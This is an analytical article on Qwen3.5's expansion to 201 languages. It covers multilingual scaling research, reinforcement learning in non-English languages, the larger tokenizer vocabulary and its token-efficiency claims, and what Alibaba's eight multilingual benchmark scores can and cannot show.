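*ATLAS* (2025) estimates both effects. Its formula predicts a model's loss (how badly the model predicts text) from the model's size, the amount of data and the number of languages, K. The part of the loss due to limited model size grows as K to the power 0.11. The part due to limited data shrinks slightly, as K to the power −0.04, because text in other languages partly substitutes for missing text in a given language. Going from 119 languages to 201 would therefore raise the first part by about 6 percent and lower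 the second by about 2 percent. This is only a rough guide for Qwen3.5, whose largest models have a different design, but it suggests that the expansion may not have done much harm.

Dag and colleagues tested whether the mixture-of-experts design, which the largest Qwen3.5 models use, makes it easier to add languages. They trained models with 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages, using 93 to 590 million active parameters, up to 32 experts and up to 200 languages. They compared loss in the same 12 languages between models trained on just those 12 and models trained on 200, with the same amount of training text in each of the 12.

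Expanding to 200 languages raised the loss of dense models by 0.0796 on average, which means they gave the correct next token about 8 percent less probability. With 32 experts, the increase was 0.0135, or 83 percent smaller. When the experiment was repeated at one model size from different random starting points, the increase was 66 to 84 percent smaller. Extra experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12 on a grammar test, but less on two everyday reasoning tests.

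If this pattern holds at larger scales, Qwen3.5's 397B model, with 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, should have lost relatively little performance by supporting extra languages, and the dense models, from 0.8B to 27B, should have lost more. This is a long extrapolation because Dag and colleagues used much smaller models and activated only one expert per token, while the 397B model activates eleven.

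A model's average performance can also recover while some languages remain worse. In another comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. It needed 1.92 times as much computation to regain its old average on the original 50, and 32 of those were still worse than before. A larger run, with 2.32 times the original computation, brought all 50 back to at least their old level. So even if Qwen3.5 beats Qwen3 on a multilingual average, it may be worse in some of the 119 languages Qwen3 supported.

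Some experiments found more harm from adding languages. In the Gamayun experiments, the same amount of English text produced a worse model when the training data also included other languages. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested a narrow task, converting non-standard spellings into standard ones. Performance peaked at two or three languages on average and had fallen by about 40 percent at 12, even though the total data grew with each language. When the researchers held the total fixed, the fall was about 52 percent. Spelling conventions are specific to each language, so this task may allow less transfer between languages than general text prediction does.

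### Reinforcement learning outside English

Alibaba credits reinforcement learning tasks with most of Qwen3.5's post-training gains but hasn't disclosed which languages those tasks were in. The Omni report says its model switched languages unprompted in long conversations, so the team designed rewards to discourage this and other conversational faults.

The largest relevant study, *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), applied reinforcement learning to nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, six of them from the Qwen3 family. The method, GRPO, has a model write several answers to each problem and then makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In each of 500 training steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems.

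The problems were computer-generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry, which became harder as the model improved. The team trained each model separately in 11 languages (English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali) and once on all 11 together. A correct answer earned one point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the desired language, which was English in one version and the language of the problem in the other.

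Rewarding English reasoning worked better, but usually only slightly. Its average advantage in the languages used for training was between 1.3 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Thinking in English can apparently make up for some of a model's weakness in a language. But a user who reads only Swahili can't follow reasoning written in English.

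A reward can only reinforce something the model already does occasionally, so Dobler and colleagues skipped native-language rewards wherever fewer than 2.5 percent of a model's initial attempts used the language. This left only Chinese for most of the post-trained Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 base models did reason in the language of the problem, so Alibaba's post-training probably removed this behavior.

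*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found much the same in the 4B version of Qwen3. The model almost always reasoned in the language of the question in English, Chinese and Russian, but almost never in Spanish, French, Arabic, Icelandic, Swedish, Swahili, Tamil or Urdu. It still scored 92.9 percent in French and Swedish, the same as in English, but only 54.3 percent in Swahili. The two studies disagree about Russian, which Dobler and colleagues kept only for the 8B model. Different prompts or problems may explain this.

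Practice in one language also helped in others. On the types of puzzle used in training, practice in Spanish improved French scores by 24.6 points, almost as much as the 25.6 points from practice in French. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points with practice in Swahili, 20.5 with practice in Telugu, the next-best single language, and 17.3 with practice in English. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 mostly on English and Chinese tasks, the model's Swahili probably improved, but by less than it could have. These results agree with the earlier finding from *English is Not All You Need* that low-resource languages gain most from being included in post-training.

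Training on a low-resource language can also harm a model's performance. When Dobler and colleagues trained post-trained Qwen3 models only on Swahili or Telugu, performance collapsed on unfamiliar tasks with English content, though not when the instructions were in the training language. Scores on harder mathematics fell more widely. Averaged over the 11 single-language runs, the post-trained Qwen3-4B's score on these problems fell by 15.7 points in the language of training and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English problems mostly avoided these losses, while training on a mixture of all 11 languages only partly avoided them.

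The team ran each experiment once and used the same settings throughout, so better tuning might reduce the damage. The puzzles are also very different from everyday requests, such as writing a letter in Fijian, which a program can't mark the way it marks a sum. The study doesn't show whether this kind of training would improve such a letter.

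## What the larger vocabulary changes

Qwen3.5's vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, up from about 150,000 in Qwen3. A larger vocabulary mainly changes how many tokens a text takes, and Alibaba probably didn't need one to add languages. A page on the documentation site Mintlify says the first Qwen model's vocabulary had 151,643 regular tokens, optimised for Chinese, English and code. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, give the same number for Qwen2.5 and found that the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 tokenizers split all 1,000 test passages identically. Alibaba therefore seems to have gone from 29 languages in Qwen2.5 to 119 in Qwen3 without changing the vocabulary.

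### How byte-pair encoding works

Qwen3.5's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, according to Keras' *Qwen3_5Tokenizer* page. To build such a tokenizer, a program starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, joins them into a new entry, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. The tokenizer then applies these joins, called merges, to new text in the order they were made.

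Suppose the sample contains the Swahili words *soma* ("read") five times, *anasoma* ("he or she is reading") four times and *anapika* ("he or she is cooking") three times. Each letter here is one byte. If the earlier pair wins a tie, the first five merges are:

| Merge | Times the pair occurs | New entry |
|---|---:|---|
| s + o | 9 | so |
| so + m | 9 | som |
| som + a | 9 | soma |
| a + n | 7 | an |
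| an + a | 7 | ana |

*Anasoma* now takes two tokens, *ana* and *soma*, instead of seven. *Anapika* still takes five, because *pika* was too rare to be added to the vocabulary. *Wanasoma* ("they are reading") never appeared in the sample but takes only three tokens, *w*, *ana* and *soma*. The first token is *w* rather than the real prefix, *wa-*, because the method chooses tokens by frequency and doesn't use grammar.

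In building a real vocabulary, the tokenizer's training algorithm ranks Swahili token pairs by frequency alongside English and Chinese ones. A language with little text in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into smaller pieces.

### Why some scripts cost more

A byte-level tokenizer can encode any script, but scripts whose letters take several bytes start with more tokens per letter. The Russian word *вода* ("water") has four letters but eight bytes, so it takes eight tokens before any merges, and the first few merges only combine the bytes back into letters.

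*The African Language Tax* (2026) measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, in 21 African languages with 11 tokenizers. N'Ko, which has its own script, needed between 8.7 and 10.9 tokens per word with every tokenizer. With OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer, English needed 1.22 and the median African language 2.29. Languages written in the Latin alphabet mostly needed between 1.2 and 4. Fijian, Hawaiian and Lingala also use the Latin alphabet, so they are probably not among the languages that need the most tokens per word in Qwen3.5, even if they have few vocabulary entries of their own.

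Before applying merges, a tokenizer usually splits text into chunks that roughly match words, and merges can't cross between chunks. Many tokenizers define a word as an unbroken run of letters. Scripts such as those of Nepali, Telugu and Thai write most vowels as marks attached to a consonant. The Unicode standard doesn't class these marks as letters, so these tokenizers cut the word at every mark.

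Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, encountered this problem while building a Nepali-English tokenizer. Adding more Nepali text barely changed fertility, the average number of tokens per word. In a controlled experiment, raising the Nepali share from 5 to 95 percent changed fertility by only 1.7 percent under the letters-only rule, but by 33.9 percent when the rule also accepted marks. With equal shares of Nepali and English, accepting marks cut Nepali from 4.78 tokens per word to 1.58. English got 2.1 percent worse because whole Nepali words displaced some English entries in the vocabulary.

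Qwen2.5 has the letters-only rule and needed 6.57 tokens per Nepali word in the same study. The Qwen3.5 tokenizer accepts marks, a small change that may matter more for Nepali, Bengali, Telugu, Khmer and Lao than the 100,000 extra entries. But accepting marks isn't enough by itself, since DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer does too and still needed 4.29 tokens per Nepali word. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of text in the Nepali script when DeepSeek built the tokenizer.

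### What "10–60%" could mean

Alibaba Cloud claims in the launch post that the larger vocabulary "boosts encoding/decoding efficiency by 10–60% across most languages". The post doesn't name the languages or define efficiency. A 60 percent gain could mean that each token carries 60 percent more text, which would cut a document's token count by 37.5 percent (1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625), or that the document needs 60 percent fewer tokens, in which case each token would carry 2.5 times as much text (1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5).

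Measured counts can cause the same confusion. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) found that Meta's Llama 4 needed 2.43 tokens per word and Qwen3 needed 3.90. The same gap can be described as Llama 4 needing 38 percent fewer tokens or Qwen3 needing 60 percent more.

The table below works this out for a document that took 100,000 tokens with the old vocabulary. The example prices are $0.32 per million tokens read and $1.28 per million written, which *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) lists for the similar Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The writing speed of 100 tokens per second is an assumption. The context limit, the most text the model can handle at once, is the 262,144 tokens that Qwen gives for the largest Qwen3.5 model.

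| | Old vocabulary | 60% more text per token | 60% fewer tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 62,500 | 40,000 |
| Price to read it | 3.2 cents | 2.0 cents | 1.3 cents |
| Price to write it | 12.8 cents | 8.0 cents | 5.1 cents |
| Time to write it | 16 min 40 s | 10 min 25 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Copies that fit in the context | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

At the lower end of Alibaba's range the definition hardly matters, since 10 percent means either 9 or 10 percent fewer tokens.

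Users may save less than this. Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning before it answers, unless the user turns this off. If it reasons in English about a question in Swahili, as the 4B version of Qwen3 almost always did, the new vocabulary shortens the question and the answer but not the reasoning.

The launch post also reports much larger speed gains, with the biggest model generating text 3.5 to 7.2 times as fast as Qwen3-235B-A22B, depending on input length. Alibaba Cloud credits these gains to the model's architecture, not the vocabulary.

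### Measured token counts

No one appears to have published a comparison of how many tokens Qwen3.5 and Qwen3 use for the same text, in any language. Most tokenizer studies from 2026 tested Qwen2.5 or Qwen3. The comparison would be easy to make, because the tokenizer is public and counting tokens takes only a laptop. The text could come from FLORES-200, a standard test set with the same sentences in 204 languages.

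Until someone does this, Google's Gemma 3 gives a rough idea of what to expect, because its vocabulary of about 262,000 entries is close in size to Qwen3.5's. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 3 with Qwen3 on FLORES-200. The score for each language is the model's token count divided by that of a 24,000-entry tokenizer built for that language alone, so a score of 2 means twice as many tokens. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

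| Language | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Change in tokens, Qwen3 to Gemma 3 | Change in text per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.96 | 0.98 | +2% | −2% |
| French | 1.22 | 1.09 | −11% | +12% |
| Somali | 1.74 | 1.54 | −11% | +13% |
| Swahili | 1.84 | 1.57 | −15% | +17% |
| Finnish | 1.82 | 1.54 | −15% | +18% |
| Bulgarian | 1.92 | 1.42 | −26% | +35% |
| Greek | 3.90 | 1.73 | −56% | +125% |
| Nepali | 4.15 | 1.45 | −65% | +186% |
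| Telugu | 6.33 | 1.61 | −75% | +293% |

If Qwen3.5's tokenizer is about as good as Gemma 3's, a gain of 10 to 60 percent in most languages is believable under either definition. English would gain nothing, and Telugu would gain more than Alibaba claims.

A tokenizer's efficiency in a language also doesn't reliably indicate whether the developer supports that language. Qwen3's tokenizer scored slightly better on Somali, which was not on Qwen3's list of supported languages, than on Swahili, which was.

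The best evidence on a newer Qwen tokenizer comes from Hakimov and colleagues, who measured fertility (tokens per word) on Wikipedia articles in 30 languages for nine models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The pattern was nearly the same for every model except Claude Opus 4.8: English, French, German and four other western European languages needed 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word, while Greek, Finnish, Hungarian and several others needed 2.6 to 3.1. Qwen3's tokenizer needed more than twice as many tokens as Gemma 3's for Greek, so a model still using it should have stood out. Alibaba therefore seems to have fixed this problem by Qwen3.6, released two months after Qwen3.5. The fix probably came with the Qwen3.5 vocabulary, but the study doesn't establish that the two generations share a tokenizer.

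The available figures for Russian are from Qwen3. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) compares 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. Its ratios imply that Qwen3 needed about 14 percent more tokens than Llama 3.1 for the same Russian text, and about 25 percent more than Gemma 2. If Qwen3.5 now matches Gemma 2, it needs about a fifth fewer tokens for Russian text than Qwen3 did.

Chiu's comparisons between Russian and English are less reliable. The paper reports that GPT-2 needs 14.9 times as many tokens per character in Russian as in English, but a byte-level tokenizer uses at most two tokens per Cyrillic letter, or about 10 times GPT-2's English rate. The Russian sample was probably longer than the English one, which wouldn't affect comparisons between tokenizers on the same Russian text.

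Fertility also depends on the kind of text. Qwen3 needed 3.90 tokens per word for Ukrainian court decisions, but *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) measured 2.82 on a general collection of Ukrainian writing. That study also found that Llama 4 had the lowest overhead for Ukrainian relative to English, even though its vocabulary has only 1,439 Cyrillic entries, so low overhead doesn't require many entries for a script.

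Total costs are an even less direct measure. When Hakimov and colleagues had models play dialogue games, Qwen3.6 cost 21 percent more to run in Russian than in English but 21 percent less in Arabic. The Arabic runs may have cost less partly because the model completed fewer games, and abandoned games use fewer tokens.

### How far 100,000 new entries go

An even split would give each of the 201 languages about 480 new entries, but related languages share many entries and developers don't divide them evenly. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenizers in 100 languages and concluded that how developers allocate a vocabulary matters more than its size. On average, a sample of text in one language used only 5.3 percent of Gemma 3's entries.

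A larger vocabulary still helps when its designers spread the entries across many languages. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) tested one method at several vocabulary sizes. With 65,536 entries, the tokenizer needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 50 of the 204 languages, and with 262,144 it did so in 170. Alibaba hasn't explained how it divided Qwen3.5's additional entries among languages.

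### The cost of a larger vocabulary

Each entry in the vocabulary has a row of numbers in the embedding matrix, which the model looks up when it reads that token. The length of a row is the model's hidden size. An output matrix with the same dimensions converts the result of the model's calculations into a score for every possible next token.

The model card for the largest Qwen3.5 model lists a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, including some unused padding, and a hidden size of 4,096. Multiplying the two gives 1.02 billion parameters for one matrix, compared with 0.62 billion for Qwen3's 151,669 entries at the same hidden size. The other sizes below come from Qwen's cards for the 27B and 0.8B models and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for the 9B.

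| Model | Hidden size | Parameters in one matrix | Share of the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 397B-A17B | 4,096 | 1.02 billion | 0.3% |
| 27B | 5,120 | 1.27 billion | 5% |
| 9B | 4,096 | 1.02 billion | 11% |
| 0.8B | 1,024 | 0.25 billion | 32% |

In the largest model, the larger vocabulary adds a trivial share of the parameters, even counting the output matrix. The 0.8B model uses a single matrix for both input and output, but that matrix still has 254 million parameters, almost a third of the model. With Qwen3's vocabulary, it would have had 155 million. The difference of about 99 million, an eighth of the model, could have gone into other layers.

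A larger vocabulary also slows each step, because the model has to score every entry before it chooses a token. Signe and colleagues timed models of several sizes with different tokenizers. In English, a model with 0.5 billion parameters took about 20 percent longer with Gemma 3's vocabulary than with Qwen3's, and one with 30 billion took 5 percent longer. In Telugu, Gemma 3's vocabulary made both models more than three times as fast, because the text needed far fewer tokens. If Qwen3.5 behaves similarly, the larger vocabulary may slow its smallest model without benefiting people who use it only in English.

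### Do fewer tokens mean better answers?

A larger vocabulary should help a model because it splits words into fewer tokens. The model can then train on more text with the same compute, and it doesn't have to piece common words together from fragments.

Regmi and colleagues tested the effect of tokenization by training three small models that differed in their tokenizer or amount of training. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With equal computation, the model that kept Nepali words whole scored 0.3899, compared with 0.4080 for the one that cut them at vowel marks. The first model had also read more text. A third model, which used the second tokenizer but read the same text as the first, took 1.59 times the computation and scored 0.3925, still slightly worse than the first. This is good evidence that very bad tokenization does harm, but the last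 gap is small and the team trained each model only once. They also didn't test whether better tokenization helped the models answer questions.

The link is much weaker when tokenizers are closer in quality. Pant and colleagues trained three small models, three times each, to answer in Nepali written in the Latin alphabet, and compared their answers with reference answers. The third column shows the chrF++ score, which measures overlap in characters and words. Higher scores are better.

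| Model | Tokens per word | chrF++ | Bits per byte |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.72 | 29.0 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.94 | 30.5 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.00 | 30.6 | 0.821 |

The model with the fewest tokens per word (the lowest fertility) did worst on both measures. It was also the smallest and was pretrained on the least text, so its tokenizer may have helped, but not enough to offset these disadvantages. The study shows that the model with the lowest fertility isn't always the best choice, but it doesn't estimate how much fertility itself affects performance.

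Across 22 models, Chiu found no tokenizer property that reliably predicted scores on English benchmarks. Across seven models and 11 languages, however, the share of words that a tokenizer keeps whole strongly predicted scores on MMLU-ProX, a translated exam, while fertility predicted them only weakly. Five Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern. For every tenfold increase in size, their scores rose by 34.9 points in English, where the tokenizer keeps 64 percent of words whole, and by 25.8 in Hindi, where it keeps 4 percent.

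However, all five Qwen2.5 models have the same tokenizer, so this compares languages, not tokenizers. English also has far more training text than Hindi. Chiu tried to correct for this using the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, and the relationship remained, but article counts are a crude stand-in for Alibaba's undisclosed training data.

The dialogue games give a clearer sign that other factors matter more than fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Mistral-Large-3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and Apertus-1.5-8B share one tokenizer, so their fertility is identical in every language, yet they averaged 40.5, 53.0 and 16.0 points out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50 percent more tokens per word than the median model in the official EU languages and still came second of the nine models with 78.9.

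Comparing Qwen3.5 with Qwen3 can't isolate the effect of the larger vocabulary, because Alibaba also changed the training data and the architecture. Measuring that effect would require training the same model twice, once with each vocabulary, and Alibaba hasn't published such a test.

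## Alibaba's own multilingual test scores

With the release, Alibaba Cloud published scores on eight multilingual benchmarks. The table compares the largest Qwen3.5 model with Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba's previous generation, and with three US models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Higher is better, and bold marks the best score in each row.

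| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMMLU | 88.5 | 84.4 | 89.5 | 90.1 | **90.6** |
| MMLU-ProX | 84.7 | 78.5 | 83.7 | 85.7 | **87.7** |
| NOVA-63 | **59.1** | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| INCLUDE | 85.6 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 86.2 | **90.5** |
| Global PIQA | 89.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 91.6 | **93.2** |
| PolyMATH | 73.3 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 79.0 | **81.6** |
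| WMT24++ | 78.9 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | **80.7** |
| MAXIFE | 88.2 | 84.0 | **88.4** | 79.2 | 87.5 |

Qwen3.5 beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking on all eight tests, by between 1.3 points (WMT24++) and 8.6 points (PolyMATH). It led the table only on NOVA-63. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each beat it on six, and GPT-5.2 on four. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a successor to Claude 4.5 Opus, on 5 February, shortly before Qwen3.5 came out. OpenAI and Google have since replaced their models too, so the table doesn't show how Qwen3.5 compares with current rivals.

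### What the eight tests ask

| Benchmark | Task | Languages | Built by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| MMMLU | School and university exam questions, translated from English | 14 | OpenAI |
| MMLU-ProX | Harder exam questions, translated from English | 29 | Researchers at the University of Tokyo and elsewhere |
| NOVA-63 | Questions from native speakers in 63 academic subjects | 14 | Members of Alibaba's Qwen team |
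| INCLUDE | Questions from local school, professional and licensing exams | 44 | An international academic group |
| Global PIQA | Everyday common sense, often about local customs | 116 | 335 researchers in 65 countries |
| PolyMATH | Mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty | 18 | Alibaba's Qwen team and academic partners |
| WMT24++ | Translation from English | 55 | Google |
| MAXIFE | Following precise instructions | 23 | Waseda University and the phone maker OPPO |

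For the exam and common-sense tests, the score is the percentage of correct answers. The scores aren't comparable between tests, partly because the tests offer different numbers of answers to choose from. MMLU-ProX offers up to ten per question, MMMLU four and Global PIQA two, so random guessing would score about 10, 25 and 50 percent. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 89.8 on Global PIQA means it knows about 80 percent of the answers.

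MMLU-ProX has the same 11,829 questions in every language. Language models translated them, and human experts checked the translations. PolyMATH also uses the same problems in every language, and its standard score gives harder problems more weight.

According to the paper *Global PIQA* (2025), researchers wrote the test's questions in languages they speak, and the official test has 100 questions per language variety. Each question describes a situation or goal and offers two solutions, only one of which works. The organizers classed 59.9 percent of the questions as culturally specific, for example because they mention a local dish or holiday. A later version covers 141 varieties, but Alibaba published its scores too early to have used it.

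Global PIQA is one of the few tests that could support Qwen's claim of cultural understanding, but its organizers note that many of the culturally specific questions can be answered from context, without knowing the dish or holiday mentioned. INCLUDE is probably better evidence for the claim, since its exams cover subjects like local law and history. Qwen3.5 scored below all three US models on both tests.

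MAXIFE (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well a model follows instructions. It combines 795 everyday requests with one to three instructions each. In one Zulu prompt, the model must write a protest song of 60 to 80 words about an unreasonable teacher, with a last sentence that repeats the first and a certain formatting mark at the start of every paragraph. Programs check 32 of the 47 kinds of instruction. An AI model judges the others, such as those about tone, and its verdicts matched those of human raters in about 95 to 97 percent of sampled cases.

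A program that counts words doesn't measure how well the Zulu is written, so a model that can follow the instructions could do well on much of MAXIFE even if it writes badly.

Liu and colleagues also define two scores. The loose score gives partial credit, while the strict score counts only instructions that the model followed completely. If a model earns 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 points on four instructions, its loose score is 50 percent and its strict score is 25 percent. Qwen reports "accuracy" on "23 settings" (English plus 22 other languages) but doesn't say which score it used.

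### Comparisons between developers

Alibaba's own staff built *NOVA-63*, the only test that Qwen3.5 led. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 93,536 questions in 14 languages. They used language models to help format the questions, had experts check their quality and screened them for difficulty. Several of them, including Junyang Lin and Dayiheng Liu, also worked on Qwen's technical reports.

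That doesn't mean Alibaba trained on the questions. Qwen3-Max-Thinking came last of the five models on NOVA-63, and Qwen3.5 did worse than two US models on PolyMATH, which the Qwen team also helped build. But the scores of the base models, which have only been pretrained, suggest that NOVA-63 suits Qwen models.

| Base model | MMMLU | INCLUDE | Nova |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.27 | 75.26 | 66.52 |
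| GLM-4.5-355B-A32B | 82.26 | 73.41 | 60.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-671B-A37B | 83.20 | 76.52 | 60.40 |
| K2-1T-A32B | 82.26 | 72.05 | 61.44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 85.82 | 79.27 | 67.55 |

The older Qwen model scored lowest of the five on MMMLU, yet on Nova it beat GLM, DeepSeek and K2, which are open-weight models from other Chinese developers, by at least 5 points. The Qwen team may collect training text from the same kinds of sources as its test questions, or it may favor questions that test what it trains its models to do. Either way, a 2.4-point lead on Nova is weak evidence that Qwen3.5 is generally better than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus at answering knowledge questions in those 14 languages.

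Post-training usually raises exam scores, and Qwen3.5 rose from 85.82 to 88.5 on MMMLU and from 79.27 to 85.6 on INCLUDE, but it fell from 67.55 to 59.1 on Nova. Alibaba probably used different questions or a different method to test the base models, so the two Nova scores shouldn't be compared.

Some of the PolyMATH scores are also hard to explain by mathematical ability. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model in the same results, scored 95.4 on a set of problems from HMMT, a US mathematics contest, but only 43.1 on PolyMATH. GPT-5.2 scored 99.4 on the contest problems and 62.5 on PolyMATH, where the smaller and older GPT-5-mini scored 67.3. Perhaps some models reached a length limit before finishing, or gave answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Alibaba hasn't published its settings for this test.

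Comparisons between two Qwen models are probably more reliable, because the same team ran both and knows how to prompt them. But part of the 8.6-point gain on PolyMATH may come from finishing and formatting answers better.

### How many of the 201 languages the tests reach

Global PIQA has by far the widest coverage, but its 116 varieties include regional forms of the same language, such as Mexican and Peninsular Spanish. It covers 101 languages by ISO 639-3 code. WMT24++ has 50 distinct target languages, fewer than its total, because it includes two varieties each of French (for France and Canada), Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Swahili.

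The tests overlap heavily. Apart from Global PIQA, they cover about 70 languages in total. Most of these are also in Global PIQA, so all eight tests together probably cover 105 to 120. Some of those may not be among Alibaba's 201, such as Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan that is in Global PIQA. The tests therefore probably cover about half of the supported languages, but a more exact estimate isn't possible without the list of 201, which is missing.

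For most of the covered languages, the only evidence may be Global PIQA, which has 100 two-choice questions in each language. At 90 percent accuracy, a score based on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so a language's true score could plausibly be 84 or 96. The average over all 11,600 questions has a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

The two individual languages that Alibaba named in its announcement were Hawaiian and Fijian. Fijian doesn't seem to be in any of the eight tests, so the published scores contain no evidence about it. Hawaiian is in Global PIQA, and the best model tested by the organizers in 2025 scored 95 percent in that language. But Alibaba's Global PIQA score is an average across languages, and it would have dropped by only about 0.3 points if Qwen3.5 had merely guessed in Hawaiian.

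A few of the smaller tests also include languages that Qwen3 didn't support. MMMLU has Yoruba, and MMLU-ProX has Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof, which is spoken in Senegal. MAXIFE has Zulu, Kyrgyz, Malagasy and Quechua, though it leaves out Spanish, German, Arabic and Russian.

### What an average can hide

The launch post and model cards don't break down the multilingual test scores by language. The only single-language results are from English and Chinese tests.

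Qwen3.5's score of 84.7 on MMLU-ProX is an average over 29 languages. Very different sets of results could produce it:

| Possible scores | Average |
|---|---:|
| 84.7 in all 29 languages | 84.7 |
| 87 in 28 languages, 20 in one | 84.7 |
| 87.6 in 26 languages, 60 in three | 84.7 |

In the second case, the model would be close to useless in one language, since random guessing scores about 10 percent. Its average would be only 2.3 points lower than if it had done as well in that language as in the others.

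Real results can look much like this. Liu and colleagues published a score for each language when they ran MAXIFE on older models. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 79.3 percent over the 23 languages but scored 39.5 percent in Quechua. Its next-lowest score was 69.0 percent, in Telugu. Leaving Quechua out would raise the average to just 81.1 percent.

The same thing happens with groups of languages. In *Global PIQA*, the best model overall averaged 91.7 percent. The best model in Western European languages averaged 95.6 percent, but no model averaged more than 80.2 percent in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Each question has two choices, so a model could score 80.2 percent by solving about 60 percent of the questions and guessing on the rest.

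Simple averages also give every language the same weight, however many people speak it, so Wolof counts as much as Chinese in MMLU-ProX. This makes the average more sensitive to low-resource languages than a speaker-weighted average would be, but readers still can't work out Wolof's score from it.

### Scoring translations with XCOMET-XXL

A sentence can have many good translations, so WMT24++ has no answer key. Alibaba scored the model's translations with XCOMET-XXL, a neural network with about 10 billion parameters that estimates translation quality. It compares each translation with the English original and, usually, with a human translation. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and Alibaba appears to have multiplied them by 100.

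XCOMET-XXL's developers started with a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, then trained it on translations that people had rated or marked for errors. Those ratings cover far fewer languages than the pretraining text, and much of the detailed error marking is for a few language pairs, such as English to German.

The metric has to apply what it learned from these ratings to other languages. This probably works well for Danish, because the underlying model was trained on plenty of Danish and the ratings include closely related languages. In a language that was rare in its training data, the model may miss a wrong verb ending or an unnatural phrase. It can still recognise names, numbers and borrowed words, so a poor translation that gets these right may score too high. A good translation may score too low because its wording is unfamiliar to the model. A score of 79 in both German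 and Zulu therefore doesn't show that the translations are equally good.

The problem is limited for WMT24++, since nearly all its languages were in the metric's pretraining text. Zulu wasn't, although its close relative Xhosa was. But Alibaba couldn't simply use the same method to check the rest of the 201 languages and dialects. Hawaiian and Fijian, for example, weren't in the pretraining text either, so their scores would mostly reflect the metric's lack of training in those languages.

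Even in well-covered languages, the scores separate strong models poorly. The twelve models in Alibaba's published results all scored between 74.4 and 80.7. GPT-5-mini scored 80.7, the same as Gemini 3 Pro and 1.9 points more than GPT-5.2. That 1.9-point difference is larger than the 1.3-point gain from Qwen3-Max-Thinking to Qwen3.5, so the gain isn't strong evidence of better translation.

The figures also can't be compared with WMT24++ scores published elsewhere. Qwen says it used a harder subset, made by labelling the test material by difficulty and rebalancing it.

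### Did the other languages improve more than English?

Qwen3.5 might do better in other languages simply because it is a better model overall. Comparing scores on an English test and its translated version can help separate general improvement from gains specific to other languages. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, and MMLU-ProX is based on MMLU-Pro, so each pair has nearly the same questions.

| Model | English test | Translated test | Gap |
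|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, base | 87.33 (MMLU) | 81.27 (MMMLU) | 6.06 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, base | 88.61 (MMLU) | 85.82 (MMMLU) | 2.79 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 85.7 (MMLU-Pro) | 78.5 (MMLU-ProX) | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 87.8 (MMLU-Pro) | 84.7 (MMLU-ProX) | 3.1 |

The cross-lingual gap fell by more than half in both pairs. The true MMLU-ProX gaps are slightly larger, because its average includes English. The gap also shrank in the base models, so pretraining seems to account for at least part of the improvement.

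Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 87 percent in English has less room to improve there. The percentage drop in errors is a fairer comparison, and by that measure too, the other languages improved more than English. Between the two base models, errors fell by 10 percent on MMLU and 24 percent on MMMLU. Between the two post-trained models, they fell by 15 percent on MMLU-Pro and 29 percent on MMLU-ProX.

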